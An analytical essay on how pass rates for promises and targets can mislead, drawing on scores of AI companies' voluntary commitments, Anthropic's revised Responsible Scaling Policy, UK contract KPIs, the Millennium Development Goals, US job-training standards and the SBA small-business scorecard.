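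Removing items that do not apply seems the best default, but it leaves companies with different sets of items, some easier than others. Palantir is no longer scored on model weights, the commitment on which the other companies did worst, so its 30.4% looks slightly better than it should beside the score of a company that had to meet all 30 indicators. A company that scores itself would also have a reason to declare hard items irrelevant. Each removal needs a published reason that someone else can check.

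The scorer should decide item by item whether a target applies. One of the four marking indicators asks companies to work with industry bodies on technical standards, which a company could do even if it doesn't make images itself. If that item stays in the denominator and Inflection fails it, Inflection's score becomes 7 ÷ 27, or 25.9%.

Scorers can also easily be inconsistent about which items apply. Inflection failed the indicator on adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty because it had no existing bounty, which is as clear a case of "does not apply" as its lack of audio. Amazon passed on audio because its flagship made none, but Stability AI failed on audio even though its flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, generates images. Wang and colleagues recorded only that they had found no relevant evidence. A rule for when an item applies, written before scoring, would probably have caught both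 inconsistencies.

### Choosing which contract results to publish

The public usually sees only part of what the buyer measures on a government contract. The British government publishes quarterly ratings of suppliers on its most important contracts. The data for April to June 2025 came out on 25 August 2026, almost fourteen months after the quarter ended. According to the notes to *Key Performance Indicators for Governments Most Important Contracts* (2026), the data covers "up to four most relevant KPIs" and is not a comprehensive assessment of the service, the contract or the supplier.

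Departments rate each KPI as "Good", "Approaching Target", "Requires Improvement" or "Inadequate". "Good" means the supplier is meeting or exceeding the target in the contract. A fifth label, "Other", may mean that the KPI was not in use that quarter, that the service was suspended or that another department is handling the contract. Some entries refer to data that the department publishes separately.

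The data exclude contracts in mobilisation, the period of preparation before a service begins. This is reasonable, because a helpdesk that hasn't opened has no service to rate. But if a supplier opens the helpdesk a year late, the delay adds nothing to the count of poor ratings.

The government publishes the separate ratings without an overall share rated "Good", so outsiders have to work it out. Kersley, in *A broken market?*, an article for the political magazine The House, counted the contracts rated "Good" in 2022:

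| Quarter of 2022 | Rated "Good" |
|---|---|
| January to March | 75% |
| April to June | 76% |
| July to September | 72% |
| October to December | 82% |

He gives 78% as the average for the year. The simple mean of the four quarters is 76%, so he may have given more weight to quarters with more contracts, but the article doesn't explain the difference. Kersley also warns that different contracts are assessed at different times, which may explain some of the change between quarters. The jump from 72% to 82% is therefore weak evidence that suppliers improved. These figures are also too old to use as an estimate of the share in 2025.

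The pass rate also depends on how the labels are treated. In a hypothetical set of 100 published ratings, 76 are "Good", 10 "Approaching Target", 8 lower and 6 "Other". The share rated "Good" is 76% of all ratings, or 81% if "Other" is excluded. If "Approaching Target" also counts as a pass, as "nearly met" did for the Treasury, the 81% rises to 91%.

Selection can do more than any of this. Suppose a contract has 20 KPIs and the supplier meets 15 of them, or 75%. A department that publishes four could show anything from 0% to 100%. Even if it drew the four at random, the chance that all of them would be passes is

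(15 ÷ 20) × (14 ÷ 19) × (13 ÷ 18) × (12 ÷ 17) ≈ 28%

A random draw would therefore make this supplier appear to meet every target more than a quarter of the time. Over hundreds of contracts, these chance differences would average out and the total would settle near 75%, but the effect of deliberate selection would remain. Departments choose the most relevant KPIs, which are likely to be the ones managers watch most closely, so performance on them may be better than on the rest. These KPIs could also be the most demanding, which would make the published share too low. It is hard to say which effect is stronger without seeing the unpublished results.

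For newer contracts covered by the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies must generally set at least three KPIs if the contract is worth more than £5 million, and must assess the supplier against all of them at least once a year. According to the UK government's *Guidance* on KPIs, they publish ratings for the three they regard as most material at the time. Those three may change during the contract, for instance when the supplier finishes setting up the service and starts running it. This makes sense for managing the contract, but it means a supplier's published ratings can improve simply because the buyer chose different KPIs.

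Here too, "Other" can mean that there is no result, for example when a buyer publishes every quarter but measures a KPI only every six months. Some contracts are never counted because the duty to set KPIs doesn't cover them, such as concessions or purchases for which the buyer considers KPIs inappropriate.

The UK government's *Key Performance Indicators (KPIs) for Governments Most Important Contracts* (2026) covers only contracts awarded under the 2015 regulations. Ratings under the 2023 Act appear on a separate service, Find a Tender. As old contracts end, long-running ones will make up more of the older series, and the share rated "Good" could change for that reason alone. Anyone tracking the trend should follow the same contracts and KPIs from one quarter to the next and report their rate separately.

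### Reporting five counts

Most of these problems shrink if whoever calculates the percentage also reports five counts, with each target the organisation has set or signed included in exactly one of them.

| Count | What belongs in it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Targets met in full | Include in the top and bottom of the fraction |
| Failed | Targets assessed and missed, with near misses shown separately | Include in the bottom only |
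| Not applicable | Targets the organisation had no occasion to meet | Leave out, and give the reason for each |
| Not assessed | Targets that apply but have no result, including those not yet due | Leave out of the main rate, and print the lowest and highest possible rates beside it |
| Not selected | Targets left out of the published set | Give the number, who chose the set and how |

Under these rules, Inflection's published score of 11 out of 30 becomes a main rate of 7 out of 20, or 35%. Seven indicators are passes. Five do not apply, four of them on marking sound and images and one on an existing bug bounty. Another five, all outside the commitment to report publicly, count as not assessed because Wang and colleagues recorded only that they had found no relevant evidence. The remaining 13 are failures, including four kinds of information that Inflection had promised to publish but for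 which they found nothing. No indicators count as "not selected", since they scored every company on all 30. Across the 25 indicators that apply, the rate would be 28% if Inflection failed all five unassessed indicators and 48% if it passed them all.

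## Allowing for different starting points and changed targets

The five counts show which targets an organisation met, but not how much it had to do to meet them. An organisation may pass with little effort if it started just below its target, or with none if it can rewrite the target. To allow for this, a scorer has to choose what to compare each result with, and that choice can change which of two organisations ranks higher.

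### Four ways to judge the same result

In an invented example, two job-training centres report the share of their trainees who found work. Ashby's rate rose from 60% to 72%, against a target of 80%. Barton's rose from 50% to 57%, against a target of 60%.

A large warehouse opened near Ashby during the year, and jobs became easier to find even for people who had not taken the course. About 70% of Ashby's trainees would probably have found work without the training. A factory closed near Barton, where the figure is about 48%.

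| Way of judging | Ashby | Barton | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached | 72% | 57% | Ashby |
| Share of the target reached | 72 ÷ 80 = 90% | 57 ÷ 60 = 95% | Barton |
| Change since the baseline | +12 points | +7 points | Ashby |
| Change compared with what would have happened anyway | +2 points | +9 points | Barton |

Both centres missed their targets, so a plain pass rate gives each of them zero.

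The level is the right figure for someone who wants to know how many trainees still need a job. A buyer checking a contract will care more about the share of the target, which is a fair comparison only if the two targets were equally hard. Change since the baseline allows for Barton's lower starting point, but it also gives Ashby credit for the warehouse.

Comparing each result with what would have happened anyway removes the effect of the local economy from the score. It is also the hardest comparison to make, because nobody can observe what the same trainees would have done without the course. The 70% and 48% are estimates, and if Ashby's estimate were seven points too high, the two centres would tie.

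### How the form of a target favours some starting points

In 2000 world leaders agreed at the United Nations on the Millennium Development Goals, which set targets for developing countries to reach by 2015. By 2005 the UN, the World Bank and others were warning that Sub-Saharan Africa would miss every one. In *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, Easterly (2009) argued that the way the targets were written made success less likely there than elsewhere. He argued that they made some of Africa's successes look like failures, though he did not claim that it was doing well on everything.

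The first Millennium Development Goal was to halve the poverty rate. In Easterly's hypothetical example, Latin America cuts its rate from 10% to 5% and Africa from 50% to 35%. Latin America meets the target and Africa misses it, although the share of the population that escaped poverty was three times as large in Africa.

A proportional cut is also harder to achieve from a high starting point. In a very poor country, growth lifts only a small fraction of the poor over the poverty line. The same growth can lift a large share of them in a richer country, where only the thin tail of the income distribution lies below the line. In Easterly's simulation, 1% growth in income cut the poverty rate by about 0.5% in the poorest countries and 4% in the richest (percent of the rate itself, not percentage points).

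The goals were also harder to meet because they measured progress on poverty from 1990, ten years before leaders agreed to them, and Africa had a bad decade in between. Suppose a region's poverty rate was 50% in 1990 and 55% in 2000. Halving the 1990 rate means cutting poverty to 25%, while halving the 2000 rate would have meant cutting it only to 27.5%. With the earlier base year, governments also have to make up for any rise in poverty from before the target existed.

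The goal for primary education was that every child complete primary school. A fixed level like this is hardest to reach for the countries that start furthest from it. The World Bank described Burkina Faso in 2003 as "seriously off-track", even though the country had expanded elementary education more than twice as fast as Western countries had at a similar stage.

When progress is measured as a percentage change, the ranking can depend on whether the measure counts people who have something or people who lack it. Suppose access to clean water rises from 50% to 60% of people in one region and from 80% to 88% in another. The share with clean water rises by 20% in the first region and 10% in the second, but the share without it falls by 20% in the first and 40% in the second. The goal was to halve the share without clean water, although development agencies usually published the share with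 it. Percentage points avoid this problem, because the first region improves by ten points and the second by eight on either measure.

Easterly compared five ways of writing the target for each of six indicators with usable data. By his count, Africa's starting point would have made 19 of the 30 combinations easier for Africa than for other regions, but the goals used one of the harder forms for all six indicators. Agencies were also reporting that Africa was failing on deaths in childbirth and HIV, but he found no reliable trends for either, so those targets should have been listed as "not assessed".

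He also checked the target of cutting child mortality by two thirds against the historical record. Mortality fell that much in only 11% of the 25-year periods between 1960 and 2005 that began with mortality above the median African country's level in 1990. Falls that large were three times as common in periods that began below that level.

Jan Vandemoortele, one of the goals' original designers, argued that they applied only to the world as a whole. Easterly reports that he also disliked calling Africa a failure. The argument about scope defends the people who wrote the goals better than the agencies that applied them region by region. The UN Millennium Project, which advised on how to reach the goals, had argued in 2005 that most or even all countries could still reach them with enough aid and reform, suggesting that it accepted the extra ambition for Africa. Easterly conceded that the goals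 had brought attention and money. He objected to agencies using them to judge performance, and a target that requires almost unprecedented progress is a poor test of performance.

The right form of target depends on its purpose. If each person who escapes poverty counts equally, the absolute change is the better measure, but someone who thinks each escape matters more where poverty is rarer should prefer the proportional change. A fixed level is the right way to count how many children still lack schooling, but it is unfair for grading governments that had very different starting points.

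### Adjusting targets for clients and local conditions

A buyer can give each organisation its own target instead of choosing one form of target for everyone. The United States did this under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, through which more than 620 local agencies trained disadvantaged people, according to Marschke (2008).

Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011), in *Setting the Standards*, describe how the Labor Department calculated the targets. It began with a result that three quarters of training centres had exceeded in an earlier period, the 25th percentile, and called this the departure point. It then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor tends to raise or lower a result, to allow for the centre's clients and local job market. If D is the departure point, the target T is

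T = D + b₁(x₁ − m₁) + b₂(x₂ − m₂) + …

Here x₁ is the centre's figure for one factor, m₁ is the average across centres, and b₁ is the estimated effect of that factor on the result.

For 1986 and 1987, the departure point for adults was 62.4% in work when they left the programme. Take a centre where 35% of trainees had dropped out of high school, against an average of 25%, and where local unemployment was 8%, against an average of 6%. Suppose that each extra point of dropouts lowers the expected result by 0.2 points and each extra point of unemployment lowers it by one. (The departure point is real, but the other figures are invented.) The target is then

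62.4 − (0.2 × 10) − (1 × 2) = 58.4%

A centre that found work for 60% of its trainees would pass, though it would have failed against the unadjusted 62.4%.

The adjusted target estimates what a fairly weak centre would achieve with similar clients in a similar place, not what those clients would have achieved without training. About three quarters of centres could still pass in the first year even if every centre's training were useless. Estimating the effect of the training usually takes a comparison group of people who did not receive it. *Lessons from the WIA Performance Measures* (Barnow, 2011) notes that routine performance systems rarely have the time or money for one.

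*One Standard Fits All?* (Barnow and Heinrich, 2010) reviews the arguments for and against formal adjustment of this kind and finds that it is rare in public programmes. The case for it is that managers shouldn't lose marks for things they cannot control, and that an adjusted score comes closer to what the programme itself contributed. It also weakens the temptation to "cream skim", or enrol the people most likely to find work anyway. Centres had good reason to do this, because their awards for beating the targets averaged 7% of their training budgets in 1987 (Courty and Marschke, 2011, *The JTPA Incentive System*).

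Under the adjusted system, a centre that enrolled more high-school dropouts got a lower target. This reduced the disadvantage of enrolling dropouts, but staff could still pick the most employable ones because they knew things about applicants that the formula did not include.

Some critics object that the statistical models often explain only a small part of the variation in results. Barnow replies that a model can predict individual results poorly and still estimate the effect of one factor, such as unemployment, quite reliably. This holds only when the model includes the right factors.

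The more serious objection is that adjustment builds low expectations into the target. Barnow gives the example of schools with poorer pupils, where a less rigorous standard for reading might perpetuate the inequality. A government could keep one standard and give those schools more money instead. Regression can't settle the matter, because it is fitted to past results. If centres found work for few dropouts in the past because they gave them little help, the model will predict similar results and set a lower target for the next centre that neglects them.

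This danger remained after states dropped the formula. When the Workforce Investment Act replaced the earlier programme in 2000, nearly all states gave up formal adjustment and negotiated targets instead. According to Courty and colleagues, Wisconsin generally set each target at its own past results or the projected national average, whichever was lower. It could therefore meet its targets by repeating weak results or by letting strong ones fall to the projected average.

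The negotiated targets also adjusted poorly to a recession. Average unemployment across the states rose from 3.94% to 5.35% over the first three years, while the average target rose from 66.4% to 70.9%. Between the 2001 and 2002 programme years, the share of states that met their target for getting older youths into work fell from 63.6% to 42.3%. Some local areas responded by limiting access for people who seemed unlikely to find or keep a job. Courty and colleagues conclude that formal adjustment is critical for targets to keep rising every year. The recession would have hurt results under any system, but the old formula would have lowered the targets as unemployment rose.

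Targets based on past performance have another weakness, which economists call the ratchet effect. A good result this year raises next year's target, so an organisation may gain by holding back. The departure point for adult employment rose from 47% in 1984 to 68% in 1988, partly because the earliest figures came from a previous programme. A centre with an adult employment rate of 60% throughout would have passed comfortably in 1984 and clearly failed in 1988.

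Barnow and Heinrich recommend that officials ask whether they can justify one standard for everyone, and that they use statistical models to inform negotiation, not to replace it. Current American practice is close to this. The U.S. Department of Labor's *WIOA Negotiations and Sanction Guidance* provides model-based benchmarks for negotiating the 2026 and 2027 targets. After the year ends, officials adjust the negotiated target again to reflect the year's actual economic conditions and participants, as the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development describes.

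The pass mark can then be set below the adjusted target. In Illinois, a local area passes if it reaches 70% of its adjusted target, according to Illinois workNet's *Performance Policy and PY 2024 Local Assessments* (2026). If the negotiated target is 70% of people in work and the adjustment lowers it to 60%, an area passes with 42%. Readers can't tell this from the pass alone, so reports should show the raw result, the adjusted target and the pass mark beside it.

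### Promises that required nothing new

An organisation can also keep a promise by carrying on as before. The clearest example in the White House study is the indicator on reporting what models can do. Every company passed it, and every company had a commercial reason to meet it anyway. The companies did keep the promise, but their passes are not evidence that making it changed what they did.

Removing this indicator lowers the total only slightly, from 53.3% to 51.7%, or 240 passes out of 464. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 240 passes are for practices that the companies had already adopted when they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, for instance six months after making it. They particularly want companies to say whether the commitment changed what they did.

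With that information, a scorer could calculate a baseline for each company. Suppose one company passes 15 of the 30 indicators but already met nine of them when it signed. It scores 50% and has added six of the 21 practices it lacked, or 29%. A second company passes 12 and had met three when it signed. It scores only 40%, but it has added nine of the 27 practices it lacked, or 33%.

Knowing when a company adopted a practice doesn't prove that its promise was the cause, since the company may have been responding to a customer or a new law. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories tended to score higher. Signing early may have pushed those companies to do more, or they may have been readier to sign because they were already doing more. Comparing them with similar companies that never signed would help, but there are few close matches because most of the leading American developers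 signed.

Existing practices should still be counted, because a promise to continue something expensive is worth having if competition would otherwise push the company to stop. A scorer can mark such an item "kept, already in place" and report how many passes carry that label.

### Promises withdrawn before they applied

Some AI developers have changed the text of their commitments. Anthropic has published enough of its old wording, and of its reasons for changing it, for outsiders to trace the changes.

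Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defining levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 but said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

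Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended this general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

Two narrower pledges to delay remain. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good. Neither pledge applies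 if even one competitor is close to having such a model and has not contained the risk.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day. Its thresholds had been more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies finished. The company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules, and it doubted that any developer could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

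Anthropic also argued in the policy document that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world might become less safe. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

These are serious reasons, although competition was not a new problem in 2026. Anthropic wrote that it had originally hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time models reached the higher levels. It also said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anyone can see that a promise has been deleted, but easier definitions would not have shown up on a scorecard at all.

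Critics were not persuaded. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI labs worthless. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the weakened pledges to pause by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as "moving the goalposts". Axios also noted that several of the reviewers already had significant concerns about advanced AI. That may have affected how harshly they judged the changes, but anyone can check whether a pledge was removed by comparing the old and new texts.

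Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so the old pledge had not yet required it to pause. Read strictly, the pledge was not broken. But it was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold when a pause became expensive, and it offers little protection if the company can withdraw it before then. "Withdrawn before it applied" would be a fairer label than "kept" or "broken".

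### Scoring the original text and the current one

A hypothetical developer made ten promises in 2023. By the end of 2026 it has kept six and missed three. The tenth is a promise to pause in circumstances that have not arisen.

The developer then publishes a new version, in which it deletes the pause and two of the promises it missed. It softens the third missed promise, from testing every model before release to testing only its major ones, which it already does. It also adds two new promises and keeps both.

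| Text used for scoring | Promises kept | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the pause left out as not applicable | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Original, with the withdrawn pause as a failure | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Current | 9 of 9 | 100% |

Only the two new promises reflect any change in conduct. Without them, the developer would still score seven out of seven under the current text. Scoring only the promises that appear unchanged in both versions does not help either, because the developer changed or deleted every promise it had missed and so scores six out of six.

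The revised text can be a better standard than the original, because a company may drop a test when a better one exists, and its new promises may be stricter than the old ones. Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, introduced reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. A scorer who used only the 2023 text would give no credit for these. Publishing pass rates against both texts avoids having to choose, provided that a promise missed before the rewrite still counts as missed.

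Readers also need a dated log that explains why the rates differ. Anthropic's published changelog provides much of the material for one:

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The time limit for a full risk assessment went from three months of improvements to a model to six | The shorter limit favoured frequent testing over thorough testing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one | Capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
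| May 2025 | The security standard for its third safety level stopped covering sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger at that level |
| February 2026 | Conditional pledges to delay replaced the general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | A pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe |

The May 2025 entry shows why the date matters. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards that month, so whether a scorer judged that it had met the standard could depend on whether they used the March or the May text. A useful log would have two more columns, showing whether the old promise had already come due and how the change affects the score.

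Anthropic's goals for future safety work will need the same treatment. It calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and plans to grade its own progress. It has said it will try not to make the goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, and that it will keep old versions online. A scorer can check whether the goals have become less ambitious only by comparing them with those old versions.

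Anthropic also lists the versions of its policy by date, and the policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026. Most of the recent entries include a marked-up comparison with the previous text, but the entry for version 3.0 has no comparison and is two sentences long, one of which refers readers to the post for a summary. This makes the largest change the hardest to trace line by line, so scorers would be wise to save a copy of every text they use.

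## Checking subgroups: when the total and the parts disagree

The American job-training programme adjusted its targets to account for some centres having harder work than others, but a plain pass rate includes no such adjustment. If one supplier has mostly hard targets and another has mostly easy ones, the first can pass a higher share of both kinds and still have a lower overall pass rate.

### Better on both kinds of target, worse in total

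In an invented example, a council hires two maintenance firms and sets each 100 targets. Some are easy, such as replacing a light fitting within a week, and others are hard, such as repairing a lift within a day.

| | Easy targets met | Hard targets met | All targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |
| Supplier B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

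Supplier A has the better rate on easy targets and on hard ones, yet Supplier B's total is 15 points higher. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It happens because each total is an average of the supplier's two group rates, weighted by how many targets of each kind the supplier had:

A: (0.2 × 95%) + (0.8 × 60%) = 67%

B: (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 82%

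Hard targets, which both firms often missed, make up four fifths of A's work but only one fifth of B's. B leads overall only because the council gave the two firms different mixes of work. The reversal can't happen when both firms have the same mix of targets.

### Pooled, averaged and standardised rates

The two totals are pooled rates, which means that the council added up all the passes and all the targets across both groups, so the larger group counts for more. It could instead take the plain average of each firm's two group rates. A third option is a standardised rate, which applies each firm's group rates to one common mix of targets. If the council expects 30% of next year's targets to be easy and 70% to be hard, the standardised rates are

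A: (0.3 × 95%) + (0.7 × 60%) = 70.5%

B: (0.3 × 90%) + (0.7 × 50%) = 62%

| Rate | Question it answers | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | What share of its own targets did the firm meet? | 67% | 82% |
| Average of group rates | How well did it do if easy and hard targets count equally? | 77.5% | 70% |
| Standardised | How well would it do on next year's mix? | 70.5% | 62% |

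The pooled rate shows what share of its jobs each firm finished on time. To choose a firm for next year's contract, the council needs the standardised rate instead. The plain average suits groups that matter equally whatever their size, such as two districts that the council has promised to serve equally well. However, it counts a group with three cases as much as a group with three thousand.

Supplier A leads by five points on easy targets and ten on hard ones, so it leads by five to ten points under any mix applied to both firms. When each firm leads in one group, the ranking can depend on the mix. If B had met 14 of its 20 hard targets, or 70%, it would lead by ten points on those and trail by five on the easy ones. The firms would then tie if two thirds of the targets in the mix were easy, and A would lead only if that share were higher. Anyone who publishes a standardised rate should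 therefore state the mix and the reason for choosing it.

### When splitting by group misleads

Suppose the council had given both firms 80 easy targets and 20 hard ones, but Supplier A neglected small leaks until 60 of its easy targets became hard. The figures in the first table would be the same, but the pooled rates would now give the fairer comparison. A caused much of its own difficult work, and comparing the firms within each group would not count this against it.

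The council can't tell from the figures alone which of these happened. It has to know how each job ended up in its group. It should classify jobs by something the supplier could not influence, such as their condition when the contract began. The same caution applies when suppliers decide which jobs are hard.

Comparisons between small groups can also mislead, because a single result can change them. Supplier A had only 20 easy targets, and if it had missed one more, its rate would have been 18 out of 20, or 90%, the same as B's. Someone can also split the results by district, month, type of building and size of job until one split favours the firm they already prefer. Choosing the groups before looking at the results, and printing the number of cases in each, makes this harder.

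### An A grade with three missed goals

A total can also hide weak groups without any reversal, because it carries much more weight than they do. The US Small Business Procurement Scorecard is an example. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, has published it every year since 2007 to grade other agencies on how much of their contract spending goes to small businesses.

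Congress requires small businesses to receive at least 23% of the value of prime contracts, which the government signs directly with suppliers. Four groups have separate goals: disadvantaged businesses, women-owned businesses, businesses owned by veterans with service-related disabilities, and businesses in HUBZones, which are urban and rural areas the government has designated for help. A business counts as disadvantaged if socially and economically disadvantaged people own and control at least 51% of it.

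Congressional Research Service's *Federal Small Business Contracting Goals* (2025) explains that SBA negotiates the overall goal with each agency. SBA proposes a figure, and the agency accepts it or suggests another. SBA then checks that the goals together reach 23% for the whole government. An agency that still disagrees can appeal to a White House office. Goals for the four groups are mostly the same for every agency. An agency that misses a goal has to explain why it did and how it will improve, but it faces no penalty.

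For each goal, the agency's achievement is its actual share divided by the goal, so an agency that awards 24% against a goal of 20% has achieved 120%. The overall grade combines four areas, according to SBA's *Small business procurement scorecard*:

- prime contracts, 50%;
- subcontracts, which prime contractors pass on to other firms, 20%;
- the change in the number of small prime contractors since the year before, 10%;
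- a review by other agencies of whether the agency's small-business office does what the law requires, 20%.

A combined score of 120% or more earns an A+, 100% to 119% an A, 90% to 99% a B, 80% to 89% a C, and 70% to 79% a D. Anything below 70% is an F.

Within prime contracts, the overall small-business share counts for 60% and each of the four groups for 10%, as set out in SBA's *Agency Small Business Scorecard Grade Calculation Methodology* (2024) for the fiscal 2023 scorecard. Each group's goal for prime contracts is therefore worth only 5% of the final grade. Applying these weights to the whole government's results for fiscal 2024, the year that ended in September 2024, gives the following:

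| | Goal | Actual share | Achievement | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All small businesses | 23% | 28.76% | 125.0% | 60% | 75.03 |
| Disadvantaged | 13% | 12.27% | 94.4% | 10% | 9.44 |
| Women-owned | 5% | 4.97% | 99.4% | 10% | 9.94 |
| HUBZone | 3% | 2.75% | 91.7% | 10% | 9.17 |
| Service-disabled veteran-owned | 5% | 5.14% | 102.8% | 10% | 10.28 |
| Prime contracts | | | | | 113.9 |

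The government missed three of the four group goals, but its score on prime contracts would still earn an A. The three misses together lowered the score by 1.5 points, while beating the overall goal added 15. If small businesses overall had received exactly the 23% goal, the score would have been 98.8, a B. With the actual 28.76%, the prime contract score would still have reached 100 even if the four groups had averaged only 62% of their goals.

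These figures assume that an agency gets full credit for beating a goal, no matter by how much. SBA certainly gives some credit for this. *The SBA's Concerning New Framing of Tribal Entity-Owned 8(a) Awards*, an analysis by the law firm Schwabe, includes a fiscal 2025 breakdown for the Defense Department in which prime contracts contribute 54.01% to the grade, though their weight is only 50%. If SBA gave no credit above 100% on any goal, the 2024 score in the table would be 98.5, and the three missed goals would lower the grade from an A to a B.

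The plain pass rate looks much worse because the government met only two of the five goals, or 40%. The Congressional Research Service counted three, which fits its own figures only if it measured disadvantaged businesses against the 5% goal in the statute. The White House had raised that goal to 13% for that year.

The groups also overlap. A contract with a firm owned by a woman who is a disabled veteran counts towards the overall goal and two of the group goals, so one large award can improve three results. Readers therefore can't add the group shares together or use them to work out how much went to small firms in none of the groups.

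Scores also varied widely between agencies. SmallGovCon's *FY2024 Small Business Scorecard Shows Strong Small Business Federal Contracting Numbers* reports a range from 87.44% at the US Agency for International Development to 130.74% at the Treasury. Even so, 21 of the 24 agencies received an A or an A+.

### More goals met, with every share lower

In fiscal 2025 the government received another A, with a score of 104.72%. But all five shares had fallen, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Small Business Contracting Goals* (2026).

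| | 2024 share | 2025 share | 2025 goal | 2025 achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All small businesses | 28.76% | 27.58% | 23% | 119.9% |
| Disadvantaged | 12.27% | 11.60% | 5% | 232.0% |
| Women-owned | 4.97% | 4.52% | 5% | 90.4% |
| HUBZone | 2.75% | 2.66% | 3% | 88.7% |
| Service-disabled veteran-owned | 5.14% | 5.01% | 5% | 100.2% |

The number of goals met still rose from two to three, because the goal for disadvantaged businesses went from 13% back to 5%. Federal News Network's *Agencies award $179B to small firms in 2025, down from 2024* (2026) notes that the previous administration had planned to raise the goal to 15% for 2025. The 11.6% share for disadvantaged businesses is 89% of the old 13% goal. With the same weights as before and no limit on credit, the score for prime contracts is 123.1 under the new goal and 108.8 under the old one. A reader who saw only the score would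 conclude that prime contracting had improved since 2024, although it had got worse for every group.

The change in the goal was deliberate. SBA (2026) presented the lower share for disadvantaged businesses as a result of its campaign against fraud and what it called discriminatory contracting, and it began proceedings to remove nearly 800 firms from the main programme for such businesses. People will disagree about whether this was progress. Reporting the achievement against both the old and new goals would at least show them that the conduct and the target changed in the same year.

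The veteran-owned share, which passed by a hundredth of a percentage point, is also doubtful. GovCon Intelligence's *The Real Small Business Scorecard*, an analysis of the 2025 results, found that SBA had counted firms that ticked a box describing themselves as veteran-owned, although a new law required it to count only officially certified firms. The analysis attributes this to a government database that doesn't yet show the certifications. By its calculation, about $6 billion of the $32.5 billion went to uncertified firms. Without that money, the share would be roughly 4.1%, and the government would again have met only two of its five goals.

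The overall share also depends on its denominator. SBA excludes contracts it thinks small firms could not realistically win, and some others, such as purchases for foreign governments. Small businesses received $179 billion in prime contracts in 2025, or 27.6% of the spending SBA counts. Federal News Network puts all federal contract spending that year at about $793 billion, which would lower the share to 22.6%, just below the government's 23% target. The comparison is rough, partly because SBA counts certain contracts in disaster areas and Puerto Rico twice.

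A group that meets its goal may still contain very unequal parts. In the programme for disadvantaged businesses, firms owned by tribes, Alaska Native corporations and similar bodies were 16% of participants in 2025 and received 67% of the money, an average of about $20.6 million each against $1.9 million for the rest. SBA's scorecard page presented this as a surprising contrast. Schwabe objected that Congress had intended it when it gave these firms special access to large contracts without competition. The split is accurate and useful for seeing where the money goes, but it doesn't show that anyone misused the programme.

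### The auditors' criticism of the scorecard

Congress ordered a revision of the scorecard for fiscal 2017 and asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to examine it. SBA cut the weight of prime contracts from 80% to 50%, doubled the weights of subcontracts and the review by other agencies to 20% each, and added the number of small contractors as a measure. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Confidence in Small Business Procurement Scorecard* (2018) found that most agencies scored lower than they would have under the old weights, but the spread of grades hardly changed.

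The 2017 results also show that agencies could earn those high grades despite missing goals. Twenty-one of the 24 agencies received at least an A, but only 18 met their overall goal for prime contracts and only nine met all four group goals. So at least three agencies received an A or better despite missing the overall goal, and at least 12 did so despite missing a group goal.

GAO had three main criticisms. The first was that SBA had changed the method without a completed plan to evaluate whether the change did any good. Officials said in June 2018 that such a plan would be premature, then told the auditors a month later that they had started one. The second was that SBA had published mistakes. It gave the Department of Education an A+ instead of an A, and in the government-wide results it swapped the scores for changes in the numbers of women-owned and veteran-owned contractors. The swapped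 scores cancelled out in the total, so only someone who checked the groups could have found the errors. The third was that SBA corrected the scorecards within days but did not at first tell readers about the corrections.

The remaining criticism concerned subcontracting figures, which prime contractors report themselves. Agency officials told GAO that they had no way to verify them. SBA had doubled the weight of these figures, its least reliable data, and gave the growing importance of subcontracting as its reason.

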